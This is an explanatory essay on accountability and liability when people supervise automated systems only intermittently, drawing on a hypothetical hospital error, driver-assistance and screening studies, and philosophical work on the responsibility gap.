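# Accountability and Liability When People Supervise Automated Systems Intermittently

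## What does it mean to supervise a machine only now and then?

Human oversight of an automated system means that people watch what the system does and step in to prevent or limit harm. Pilots and power-plant operators worked this way long before anyone applied the idea to artificial intelligence. Today the person often watches only part of the time. Drivers let a partly automated car steer until they need to take over, remote staff help a robotaxi that has stopped, and officials review a fraction of the decisions an automated benefits system made overnight. Intermittent supervision lets one person cover far more decisions than they could make themselves, but nobody looks at most of those decisions. When one causes harm, it is often unclear who should have caught it, who has to explain it and who has to pay.

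In a hypothetical hospital, a program sorts 4,000 blood results a day, filing each one as normal or sending it to a doctor. Each morning, a nurse checks a random 200 of the previous day's results and corrects any that look wrong. One Tuesday, the program files a dangerously high potassium level as normal. The result is not among the nurse's 200, no doctor sees it, and on Thursday the patient's heart stops. He survives with brain damage. This is a missed error, meaning a harmful error that no person stopped in time, whether or not anyone saw it.

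The nurse is the supervisor, the person whose job is to watch the system. The hospital is the deployer. It uses the program and decided that 200 checks were enough and could wait until morning. The software company that built the program is the developer. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, makes much the same distinction between deployers and developers, which it calls providers. One party can hold two of these roles. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps, often ask their users to approve an action, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that this makes it harder to tell the user from the overseer.

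### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define "in the loop" and "on the loop" by the person's causal role. Engineers and lawyers usually describe these arrangements by where the person stands, which Baum and Laux find more confusing than helpful. Under their definitions, a human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. They call this a gate. A human is on the loop if the system produces outputs by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. They call this a switch. A rough test is whether results still go out when the person is absent. They do with a switch, but with a gate they are held up.

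On a scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer at level five acts if the human approves, while at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. If the human does not respond, the computer does nothing at level five but goes ahead at level six. Baum and Laux regard that as a change of kind, although the scale treats it as one more step.

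A gate is not necessarily the better safeguard. If the hospital made the nurse click "release" on all 4,000 results, the nurse would be in the loop but would have only about seven seconds per result in an eight-hour shift. Baum and Laux argue that a person who approves everything without real judgement is still a gate but not an overseer in any useful sense, and that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly describes approval of every decision as the strongest and slowest form of oversight, one that turns into rubber-stamping as the volume rises.

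The right label also depends on the decision being supervised. If a car waits for the driver's confirmation before changing lanes but picks its own route around traffic, the driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route.

Some sources use these terms differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives, reviews overall performance, and learns of harm to individuals late. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reserve "control" for measures that act before or during operation and use "oversight" mainly for governance and later review. A company that promises human oversight can therefore mean either a person who can stop a decision or a quarterly audit.

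### Before, during and after the decision

Baum and Laux distinguish three timings of on-the-loop oversight. In live monitoring, which they call synchronous, a person follows the system as it runs and can intervene at once. In periodic review, which they call asynchronous, a person checks logs or past cases, perhaps daily or weekly, and adjusts the system in response. In anticipatory oversight, also their term, a person sets limits before the system runs and later revises them based on what it did.

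Of the three, only live monitoring can change the decision at hand. Someone who intervenes before the system's output takes effect replaces that output, and for that one decision becomes as necessary to the result as a person in the loop. After that point, they can change only the process, by moving a threshold or having the developer retrain the program, which affects only future decisions. The distinction depends on whether the output has taken effect, not on how much time has passed. If the hospital held back every result until the nurse had finished the morning check, Baum and Laux would class the check as live monitoring with a delay, because the nurse could still stop a result before it took effect.

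Periodic review is better at revealing a recurring fault than at catching each error. Suppose the program makes ten dangerous errors a day and the nurse recognises every one that comes up. The 200 checks cover 5 per cent of the results, so each error has a one-in-twenty chance of reaching the nurse, and on about 60 per cent of days none will (0.95 to the tenth power). Over twenty days, the nurse sees about ten of the program's 200 errors. That is probably enough for the hospital to learn that the program has a problem with potassium, but the other 190 or so will have gone through by then.

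The line is less clear when harm develops slowly. If the potassium result had turned up in Wednesday's sample, the nurse could have phoned the patient a day before his heart stopped. The program's decision had already taken effect by then, but it had not yet harmed him. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists reversing faulty decisions among the things an overseer can do. That is often possible in a hospital or a benefits office, but not after a collision.

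People can set limits on an automated system in advance, so nobody has to be on duty when it makes a decision. Emergency braking happens too fast for a driver to correct, as Baum and Laux note, but a person can adjust beforehand the distance at which the brakes trigger. The hospital could have barred the program from filing any potassium level above a fixed value as normal. That rule would have caught this result, but not a danger that no one had thought to write a rule for.

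### What prompts the person to look

Oversight also varies in what triggers a check. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) ask organisations to record whether monitoring is continuous, scheduled or triggered by an event. Sampling is a fourth type.

A scheduled check, such as a weekly audit, happens at fixed times and comes too late for an error that causes harm between checks. Sampled checks, like the nurse's, cover only some cases and miss the errors in the rest. A triggered check happens only when the machine signals for one, so it depends on the machine detecting its own problems. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, warns against relying on this. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains that a system may register high uncertainty and still continue if its designers gave it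 no way to hand over to a person. The potassium result would not have triggered a check, because the program had classed it as normal.

Some supervisors are expected to watch continuously but rarely need to act, like the driver of a partly automated car. They are present for every decision but may not be paying attention, because people tend to check a system less when it usually works. Psychologists call this automation complacency.

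A person who rarely intervenes may still be supervising a machine properly. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) treats rare intervention as the goal and argues that if users had to step in repeatedly, the organisation would do better to replace or reconfigure the system. In one of Herrmann's examples, a driver pauses a self-parking car while a group of preschoolers goes by, then lets it resume. How much checking is enough depends on the stakes, and the EDPS (2026) advises organisations to make oversight more formal and robust as the risk to individuals rises.

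A pilot scheme in Utah combines several of these arrangements. Since January 2026, an AI service called Doctronic has handled requests to renew existing prescriptions, at $4 each. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), a physician approves every renewal in the first phase before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second phase, a clinician reviews renewals soon after the system issues them, and in the third, clinicians review a random sample. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) puts the first phase at 250 requests in each group of medicines and the second at the next 1,000. The later sample is about 10 per cent, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The doctor thus moves from approving every renewal in advance to being on the loop, reviewing a fraction of them afterwards. In every phase, the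 system may renew only medicines on a fixed list and must pass certain cases to a clinician, such as when it finds a newer prescription with a different dose.

The scheme has produced little evidence so far about its later phases. In July, doctors were still reviewing every refill, but Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported that the company expected to fully automate refills soon. From January through September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to company data reported by Nonalgorithmic.

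### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility, accountability and liability mean different things, though people use the words almost interchangeably after an accident. Moral responsibility is about whether someone deserves blame or credit for what happened. In most philosophical accounts, as Sterz and colleagues summarise them, it depends on a causal connection to the event, enough knowledge of the situation, and control over one's own actions. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate, or exposure to a legal penalty, for harm or a breach of law. The nurse may have to account to a manager for Wednesday's checks without deserving any blame, and the hospital may have to pay even if no individual there did anything wrong.

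Utah's contract with Doctronic relaxes a doctor's accountability to the licensing authority but leaves liability unchanged. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report every month on how often its system and the reviewing physicians agreed, and makes it fully responsible for monitoring. The state's licensing division agrees not to discipline a prescriber who had no direct contact with the patient and whose only part in a renewal was being named on it. Injured patients keep whatever legal remedies they had, but who is liable remains unsettled. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not worked out whether the company is liable for mistakes as a signing doctor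 would be, mostly because no one had yet brought them the question.

Five legal ideas decide most disputes of this kind, though the details differ from country to country.

Negligence is harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care owed to them. The hospital might be negligent if it knew that the program mishandled potassium and still left the nurse with 200 random checks.

Under product liability, a manufacturer or seller is legally responsible for injuries that a defective product causes. The patient could sue the software company, claiming that a flaw in the program misfiled his result, if the law where he lives treats software as a product.

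Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness, and product liability is often strict, at least in part. Under such a rule, the software company would owe compensation for a defect even if it had tested the program as thoroughly as possible.

An employer is generally liable for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, which lawyers call vicarious liability. If the potassium result had been among the 200 and the nurse had carelessly clicked past it, the hospital would have to pay for the nurse's mistake.

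Comparative fault divides responsibility for a loss by percentage. A court might assign 60 per cent to the software company, 30 per cent to the hospital and 10 per cent to the patient for ignoring two days of palpitations. The patient's damages would then fall by 10 per cent.

### The claim and its parts

Regulators and consultants often propose a human overseer as the remedy for these difficulties. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* observes that the EU's AI Act relies on oversight as a main way of reducing risk, and that consulting firms recommend it as a basis for accountability. Sterz and colleagues find that people also hope it will increase trust. A human on the loop is therefore expected to lower legal and ethical risk and to build trust, but evidence for one of these effects may not be evidence for the others.

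The most basic question about supervision is whether it reduces harm. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes injuries less likely or less severe, which accident records and experiments can test. Whether the supervisor can fairly be held responsible for a missed error is a separate question that depends on what that person could know and do. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The legal questions cover both the damages an organisation pays after an accident and its compliance with statutes that require oversight, as Article 14 of the AI Act does for high-risk systems. There are also questions of trust, including whether a human on the loop makes people more willing to rely on a system and whether that reliance is justified. The EDPS cautions that deployers and the people affected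 may wrongly assume that a human operator will catch every anomaly.

Sterz and colleagues see no inherent conflict between reducing risk and these other aims. In a particular workplace, though, a measure can serve the other aims without reducing risk. Suppose that after the accident the hospital has the nurse sign a daily statement that the program is working properly. The patient's family now has a named person to hold responsible, and the public may feel reassured. But the nurse still opens 200 results, and the next potassium error still has a 95 per cent chance of not being among them.

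## Does occasional intervention prevent harm?

A supervisor prevents harm by looking at an error, recognising it as one and correcting it in time. If any of those steps fails, the error gets through. A short formula gives the number that do:

missed errors = N × e × (1 − s × d × c)

N is the number of actions the system takes, and e is the share of them that are harmful errors. The supervisor looks at a share s of those errors, recognises each one they look at with probability d, and corrects each one they recognise in time with probability c.

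Suppose a system takes 10,000 actions and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, making 100 errors. The supervisor looks at 20 of the errors, recognises 14 of those (70 per cent) and corrects 12 or 13 of the ones they recognise (90 per cent). About 87 errors go uncorrected.

The figures are hypothetical, but changing them one at a time shows how each affects the number of errors that get through. A supervisor who recognised and corrected every error they looked at would still miss the 80 they never saw. Halving the system's error rate, with the original supervisor, would leave about 44. Looking at all 100 errors would leave 37, provided the extra work did not make the supervisor less careful. If the extra work meant that each check was rushed and d fell from 70 to 20 per cent, 82 errors would get through, hardly fewer than in the original example.

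Even an alert supervisor may have little chance of correcting an error in time. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the supervisor influence, such as a stop button that does not work. The supervisor may also run out of time. A driver, for example, may have only a few seconds to act.

### Errors the machine does not flag

When a supervisor checks cases at random, s is the share of cases checked. In many systems, the program instead selects cases by confidence score. It gives each output a score and passes the output to a person only if the score is low.

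Suppose 40 of the 100 errors have low scores and the program sends all 40 to the supervisor. With d and c as before, the supervisor corrects about 25 of them and 75 errors get through. This is better than the random check because the supervisor spends time on cases that are more likely to be wrong. But the other 60 errors have high scores, so nobody looks at them, however well trained or attentive the supervisor is. The misfiled potassium result in the hospital example was an error of this kind.

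Sterz and colleagues describe a more sophisticated version that uses conformal prediction. The program produces a set of possible answers, and the method guarantees that the set contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, say 95 per cent. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it. If it has several, a person picks from them. On some tasks, people choose more accurately when they are limited to the set. But up to 5 per cent of the sets may not contain the right answer. If such a set has one answer, the system acts on it without human review, and if it has several, the person has no correct option to pick. Average accuracy can therefore improve even though the supervisor can no longer correct some errors. To find those errors, the organisation also has to check some of the single-answer cases.

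Engineers call the equivalent problem in cars a silent failure, in which the driving system can no longer handle the situation but does not prompt the driver to take over. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) tested drivers on six silent failures in a simulator. The driver could see the hazard in three of them, while only the surrounding context hinted at it in the other three. Every participant first practised on another silent failure. People who have just rehearsed a failure are probably more alert than a commuter whose car has worked well for months, so experiments like this may overstate how often drivers would notice silent failures in real life.

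### Attention and skill

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave that operator the tasks they could not automate. These include watching for rare failures, which people do badly, and taking over when something has gone wrong. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation, and the operator no longer gets the practice. Sterz and colleagues note the same irony in AI oversight, where the people whose mistakes a system was supposed to avoid end up supervising it.

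People get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge cited research suggesting that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Railways have tried to counter this with pedals and buttons that drivers must press at intervals to prove they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) reports, from a review of earlier research, that drivers learn to respond automatically and can keep doing so after they have stopped taking in what is happening around them.

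Automation complacency comes from the system's good record and can build up over weeks or months. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin gives the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 as an example of inattention to a reliable system. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, malfunctioned, and the pilots did not check the engine instruments for several minutes. Htin writes that by the time the autopilot disengaged, they were too detached from the situation to recover from the dive. Psychologists call this a loss of situational awareness, meaning that the person no longer knows what state the system is in or what it is about to do.

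Skills can fade as well. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at Polish endoscopy centres, before and after the centres began using AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations beforehand and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes at the centres could account for some of the drop.

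Because of these effects, a supervisor can become less reliable as the machine improves. This matters most when the supervisor was catching a large share of the errors. The supervisor in the example above stopped only about 13 per cent, so a large improvement in the system would easily make up for losing the supervisor altogether. A driver may catch far more. Suppose a partly automated car makes 100 dangerous errors and an attentive driver corrects 95 of them, leaving five. A software update then halves the errors to 50. If the driver relaxes and now corrects only 80 per cent, ten get through, twice as many as before.

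### What drivers do while the car steers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, has followed drivers through their first month with partial automation, which keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one ahead. In *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, lead researcher Ian Reagan reported that after a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

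In a later study by the institute and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist for four weeks. Volvo updated the software twice during the research, so the researchers compared three groups that had used different versions. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that all three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist on than off. The first two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month, while the third was distracted more than 30 per cent of the time throughout. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* records only nine or ten people in each group, too few to show whether the updates made a difference.

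The institute also studied 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Tesla's Autopilot checked for attention by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it displayed a reminder, then sounded louder alarms, and finally slowed the car to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. About half the time, they had at least one hand on the wheel but were not moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

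Drivers quickly learned to satisfy the system's checks, as the train drivers had with their pedals. Between the first and fourth weeks, initial reminders rose by 26 per cent per mile driven with Autopilot, while escalations fell by 64 per cent. Video showed that around the time of each alert, drivers were looking away from the road, doing other things and taking both hands off the wheel more than before. A manufacturer looking only at the escalations might wrongly conclude that they were paying more attention. The sample was small, though, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

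Drivers took about three seconds on average to respond to a reminder, usually by nudging the wheel. A car at 70 miles an hour travels about 94 metres in that time. Taking over in an emergency is harder, because the driver must work out what is wrong and then choose what to do. A person can therefore recognise an error and still not have time to correct it.

### Crash records

The automation might prevent more crashes than the distraction causes. Jessica Cicchino tested this in *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), using police-reported crashes from 17 American states between 2013 and 2022. She compared crash rates per mile on motorways and similar roads for Nissan Rogues and BMWs with different combinations of equipment.

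Compared with Nissan Rogues that had no crash-avoidance features, those with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 49 per cent fewer crashes in which they hit the car in front. Those that also had Nissan's partial automation, ProPILOT Assist, had 62 per cent fewer. The further reduction was probably due to something else about the cars or their owners, because Cicchino found a similar advantage on roads with limits of 35 miles an hour or less, where drivers would seldom use the system. IIHS (2024) suggests headlights, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better ones and the difference in crash rates was greatest in the dark. For BMWs, Cicchino found no significant reduction in lane-departure crashes.

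Insurance claims show a similar pattern. IIHS reports that Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and emergency braking had 8 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles, and that adding ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction. The institute's president, David Harkey, called partial automation "a convenience feature".

Cicchino did not find that partial automation made crashes more common either. The extra distraction and assistance may roughly cancel out, or drivers may use the systems too rarely for either to affect the crash numbers. She also cites a field study in which Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with partial automation on than when driving manually in similar conditions. None of the crash or claims data show whether a system was on at the time, and the cars were already five to 11 years old in 2024, so newer systems may do better.

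The best evidence in favour of newer systems comes from PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the American government. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) uses equipment records for 98 million vehicles, 7.7 million of which had been in crashes. It examines crashes in which a single car left the road and someone was at least moderately injured. Cars with lane-departure warnings and lane-keeping assistance, which steers only when the car drifts, had 9 per cent fewer of these crashes than cars with neither (margin of error 5 to 13 per cent). Cars that also had lane centring, the continuous steering used in partial automation, had 11 per cent fewer (5 to 16 per cent). These ranges overlap almost entirely, so lane centring may have added nothing. For fatal and serious crashes, only the package with lane centring had a statistically significant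 benefit, a 12 per cent reduction (1 to 21 per cent). This is encouraging, but the result is for the whole package, and PARTS had no data on whether drivers had switched the features on.

Automatic emergency braking has a much larger effect, and it shows that occasional intervention can prevent harm when a machine does the monitoring. PARTS found that it was associated with 49 per cent fewer crashes into the vehicle in front, and 55 per cent fewer such crashes with at least moderate injuries. A study by the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute and General Motors put the reduction in injury crashes at 57 per cent (UMTRI, 2026). The roles are the reverse of those in partial automation. The person drives, which keeps them involved, and the machine monitors continuously but rarely intervenes.

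Cars can also have a low crash rate without a driver ready to take over. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years, and ran into the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often. For the comparison, the researchers read descriptions of the incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Their study does not compare Waymo's cars with supervised ones.

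### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Reviewers in hospitals and offices usually have more time than drivers, but they may find errors harder to recognise. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes a hypothetical diagnostic program that is right 90 per cent of the time, supervised by doctors who are right 80 per cent of the time. In 100 yes-or-no diagnoses, the program gets ten wrong. If the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the program's, a doctor who overrides it at every disagreement will fix eight of those errors but overturn 18 of the 90 correct diagnoses, doubling the number of errors from ten to 20. The doctor can reduce errors only by knowing which disagreements to act on.

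The formula for missed errors leaves out errors that the supervisor adds. In the example with 10,000 actions, a supervisor who checks a random 20 per cent sees 1,980 correct actions and 20 errors. If they wrongly override 1 per cent of the correct actions, they create about 20 new errors, more than the 12 or 13 they prevent.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. According to In-Mind's summary of the research, adding a person tends to make decisions less accurate when the AI is the better performer. When the person was the better performer, the combination did better than either alone. Gaube and colleagues call it "synergy" when a team outperforms both its members, and treat this as the most demanding standard for oversight. A supervisor who only takes over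 when the system fails does not have to meet that standard.

People can also defer too much. Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided participants through a simulated fire. The robot had malfunctioned earlier, yet every participant followed it instead of using a clearly marked exit. Psychologists call this automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own judgement. Telling supervisors to be more sceptical would reduce these mistakes but would probably also make them override more correct outputs.

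### Overseers and discrimination

Legislators often expect human oversight to prevent discrimination as well as accidents. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 members of the public play applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. They also received money that they could invest and then chose how much to pay back, as a stand-in for creditworthiness.

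The researchers used the results to train programs that predicted how well an applicant would do. The "fair" programs used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" ones also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, with advice from a fair program, a generic program or none. Their pay depended on the performance of an applicant they had chosen. The researchers told those advised by a generic program that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

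Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic advice as readily as the fair advice. They tended to prefer women when they worked without AI, but discriminated against both women and Italians when they used the generic program. The fair program removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. The professionals' stated preferences affected their choices as much with either program as without one, so a fair program did not cancel out a biased overseer's bias.

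Even when the program rated one applicant well above the other, participants picked the higher-rated one only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals were averse to the algorithm and overrode it partly to suit their own preferences. An earlier experiment, published by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in 2019, also found bias in how people use advice. When participants saw a program's estimates of the risk that defendants would reoffend, they raised their own estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones.

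The Joint Research Centre experiment was a game with small payments, and real recruiters know more about the applicants and have more at stake. The participants were also in the loop, since they made every choice themselves. A supervisor on the loop who sees only some decisions is likely to find discrimination harder to detect. A reviewer who sees one rejected application often cannot tell whether the program would have accepted the same person under a man's name. The pattern appears only across many decisions, which is why Gaube and colleagues assign the assessment of fairness between groups to longer-term monitoring of combined data.

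Some overseers may also notice unfairness and let it pass. Gaudeul and colleagues held follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals and found that the interviewees put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The interviewees also asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

### When supervisors do catch errors

The most encouraging field evidence comes from a child-abuse hotline in the United States, where staff used a program's risk scores to help decide which calls to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova reported in 2020 that a fault had made the program show wrong scores in some cases. Staff were less likely to follow the program in those cases, even though they needed a manager's approval to override it. They also had other information, including what the caller had told them. Someone who sees only the program's output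 is much less likely to notice that it is wrong.

Htin proposes designing systems to protect this kind of independent judgement. A judge, for example, would have to write down their reasoning before seeing a defendant's risk score. If the two differed, the system would prompt the judge to reconcile them. The extra step takes time, so it suits a courtroom better than a queue of thousands of cases.

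Second readers can improve detection too. In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. A Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women compared this with a system in which an AI program rated every image, sending the riskiest to two radiologists and the rest to one. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that the AI-supported system detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard double reading, while radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings. The trial supports using AI to decide where a second person should look, but it did not test letting AI decide whether anyone looks at all, because at least one radiologist still read every image.

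Alerts seem to work best when they warn of a specific danger and reach someone who is already engaged in the task. In the General Motors study, alerts about traffic in the next lane were associated with 13 per cent fewer lane-change crashes. PARTS found no significant reduction in road-departure crashes from lane-departure warnings alone, but it did find one for cars that could also steer back into the lane. Autopilot reminded drivers when it detected no movement on the steering wheel, and drivers learned to satisfy the reminders by moving the wheel.

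Keeping the driver involved may also help. Some partial automation systems stay on when the driver makes a small steering correction, while others switch off and must be reactivated. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners. Those whose systems stayed on were 40 to 48 per cent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. These were stated intentions, and people who choose different makes of car may differ. *When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of how drivers take back control, suggests that drivers given a controlled mental task during automated driving may be more consistently ready than those who only supervise. According to the study, a driver can also appear to be coping while under heavy mental strain, so a system that monitors only behaviour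 may misjudge the driver's readiness.

Sterz and colleagues note that training supervisors and showing them the program's confidence scores have each helped in some studies but not in others. When the program is wrong, a high confidence score encourages the supervisor to accept the error.

A better interface can make oversight less tedious without necessarily helping people catch more errors. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not see whether their comments changed anything. The researchers then added a filter for choosing which conversations to review, which made the task more interesting,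 and a way to share examples with other tutors, which made it less isolating. The study did not measure whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes. The tutors understandably remained unsure whether their corrections mattered, since the team used their feedback to update the assistant only once in the three months. The lecturer had wanted to check the quality of the feedback first.

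## What is a part-time supervisor accountable for?

Two of the conditions for blame, control and knowledge, go back to Aristotle, who excused people for what they did under force or in ignorance. A supervisor who checks in only occasionally can lack both control and knowledge for most of the day.

The nurse in the hospital example had no control over the potassium result, which was not among the 200. In a vehicle, a handover can come too late to give the person any control. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 first warned its safety driver 0.2 seconds before impact. That is roughly human reaction time, according to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025).

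The supervisor may lack two kinds of knowledge. They may not know that a particular case exists, as the nurse did not, or where the system tends to go wrong. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who uses a program that recommends diabetes treatment, unaware that it is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds.

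Ignorance does not excuse someone who is to blame for it. In "Culpable Ignorance" (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discussed a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes with too much oxygen, having never read the journal article that warned against it. The doctor is at fault for the earlier failure to read the article. A driver who puts on a film while the car steers is in a similar position, but one whose attention fades after an hour of empty motorway is not, because research on vigilance suggests that nearly anyone's would. Blame for a missed error therefore often depends on an earlier decision, which someone other than the supervisor may have made.

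### Four kinds of lapse

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A supervisor can fail at any of these steps, and each failure raises a different question about blame.

A supervisor who doesn't check a result is at fault only if checking it was part of the job. Suppose a program handles 4,000 results and a nurse is assigned to check 200 of them. Once the nurse has opened all 200, the task is done, even if the program's worst error was among the other 3,800. But the nurse would be at fault for opening only 50 and signing for 200, even if the program made no mistakes that day.

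A supervisor who looks and fails to notice a problem should be compared with a competent person who had the same screen and the same amount of time. Most nurses would recognise a dangerously high potassium level if they had a minute to read the result, but they might not if they had seven seconds and the program had already labelled it normal. Investigators can easily be too harsh because they know the outcome. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was.

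Someone who notices an error and does nothing has the knowledge that blame requires, so whether they are to blame depends on whether they could have acted. Chiodo and colleagues list both insufficient power and a lack of courage among the ways oversight fails. The two can look alike from outside, for example when a reviewer has a working stop button but a manager who punishes people for pressing it.

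Silence can also count as a kind of approval. Baum and Laux point out that a person who watches an output and deliberately leaves it alone certifies it, even though they make no causal difference to it. A supervisor has therefore vouched for a wrong decision they watched go through, but not for one they never saw.

A mistaken override is the easiest lapse to trace to the supervisor, because the machine would have been right if left alone. But the supervisor acted on whatever information the machine supplied. An organisation that punishes mistaken overrides more severely than missed errors will also teach its staff to stop overriding. According to Mondaq's *Doctors bots and the buck*, Medical Protection, which defends clinicians, warns that doctors may face negligence claims for rejecting a sound recommendation or for following a bad one.

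### Accepting the role

One view is that the supervisor is answerable because they took the job. Under American aviation regulations, for example, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) notes that this rule has stayed the same for decades while autopilots have taken over most of the flying. In 2015, the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens defended a version of this view for military robots, proposing that a person could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever a robot did, even without any causal link to its actions.

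But agreeing to a role does not give anyone the ability to perform it. The nurse may have had little choice about taking on the morning check and no way of knowing how often the program failed. Champagne and Tonkens can answer this objection because they had in mind a person of high standing who accepts the risk in exchange for the prestige of an office. On that reading, their argument applies to the medical director who approved the program and hardly at all to the nurse. The nurse accepted a task and can fairly be asked to explain how they carried it out, but accepting it does not make them answerable for every result the program files.

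### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in a 2004 paper about machines that learn. People normally hold a machine's operator or manufacturer responsible because one of them could have predicted what it would do. Matthias argued that a system that rewrites its own rules from experience can behave in ways that neither can predict, so blaming either would be unfair. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that its traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover some of the harm they cause.

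Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). Suppose a weapon that selects its own targets bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that it could choose badly, the commander did not pick the target, and punishing the machine achieves nothing because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war is just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

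Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. In "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021), Daniel Tigard treats responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. On his view, people can still demand explanations and better conduct when nobody meets the strictest conditions for blame. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that the important question about weapons is whether the technology distributes risk fairly, not the one Sparrow had asked. They think the public is responsible for regulating the technology's design with that in mind.

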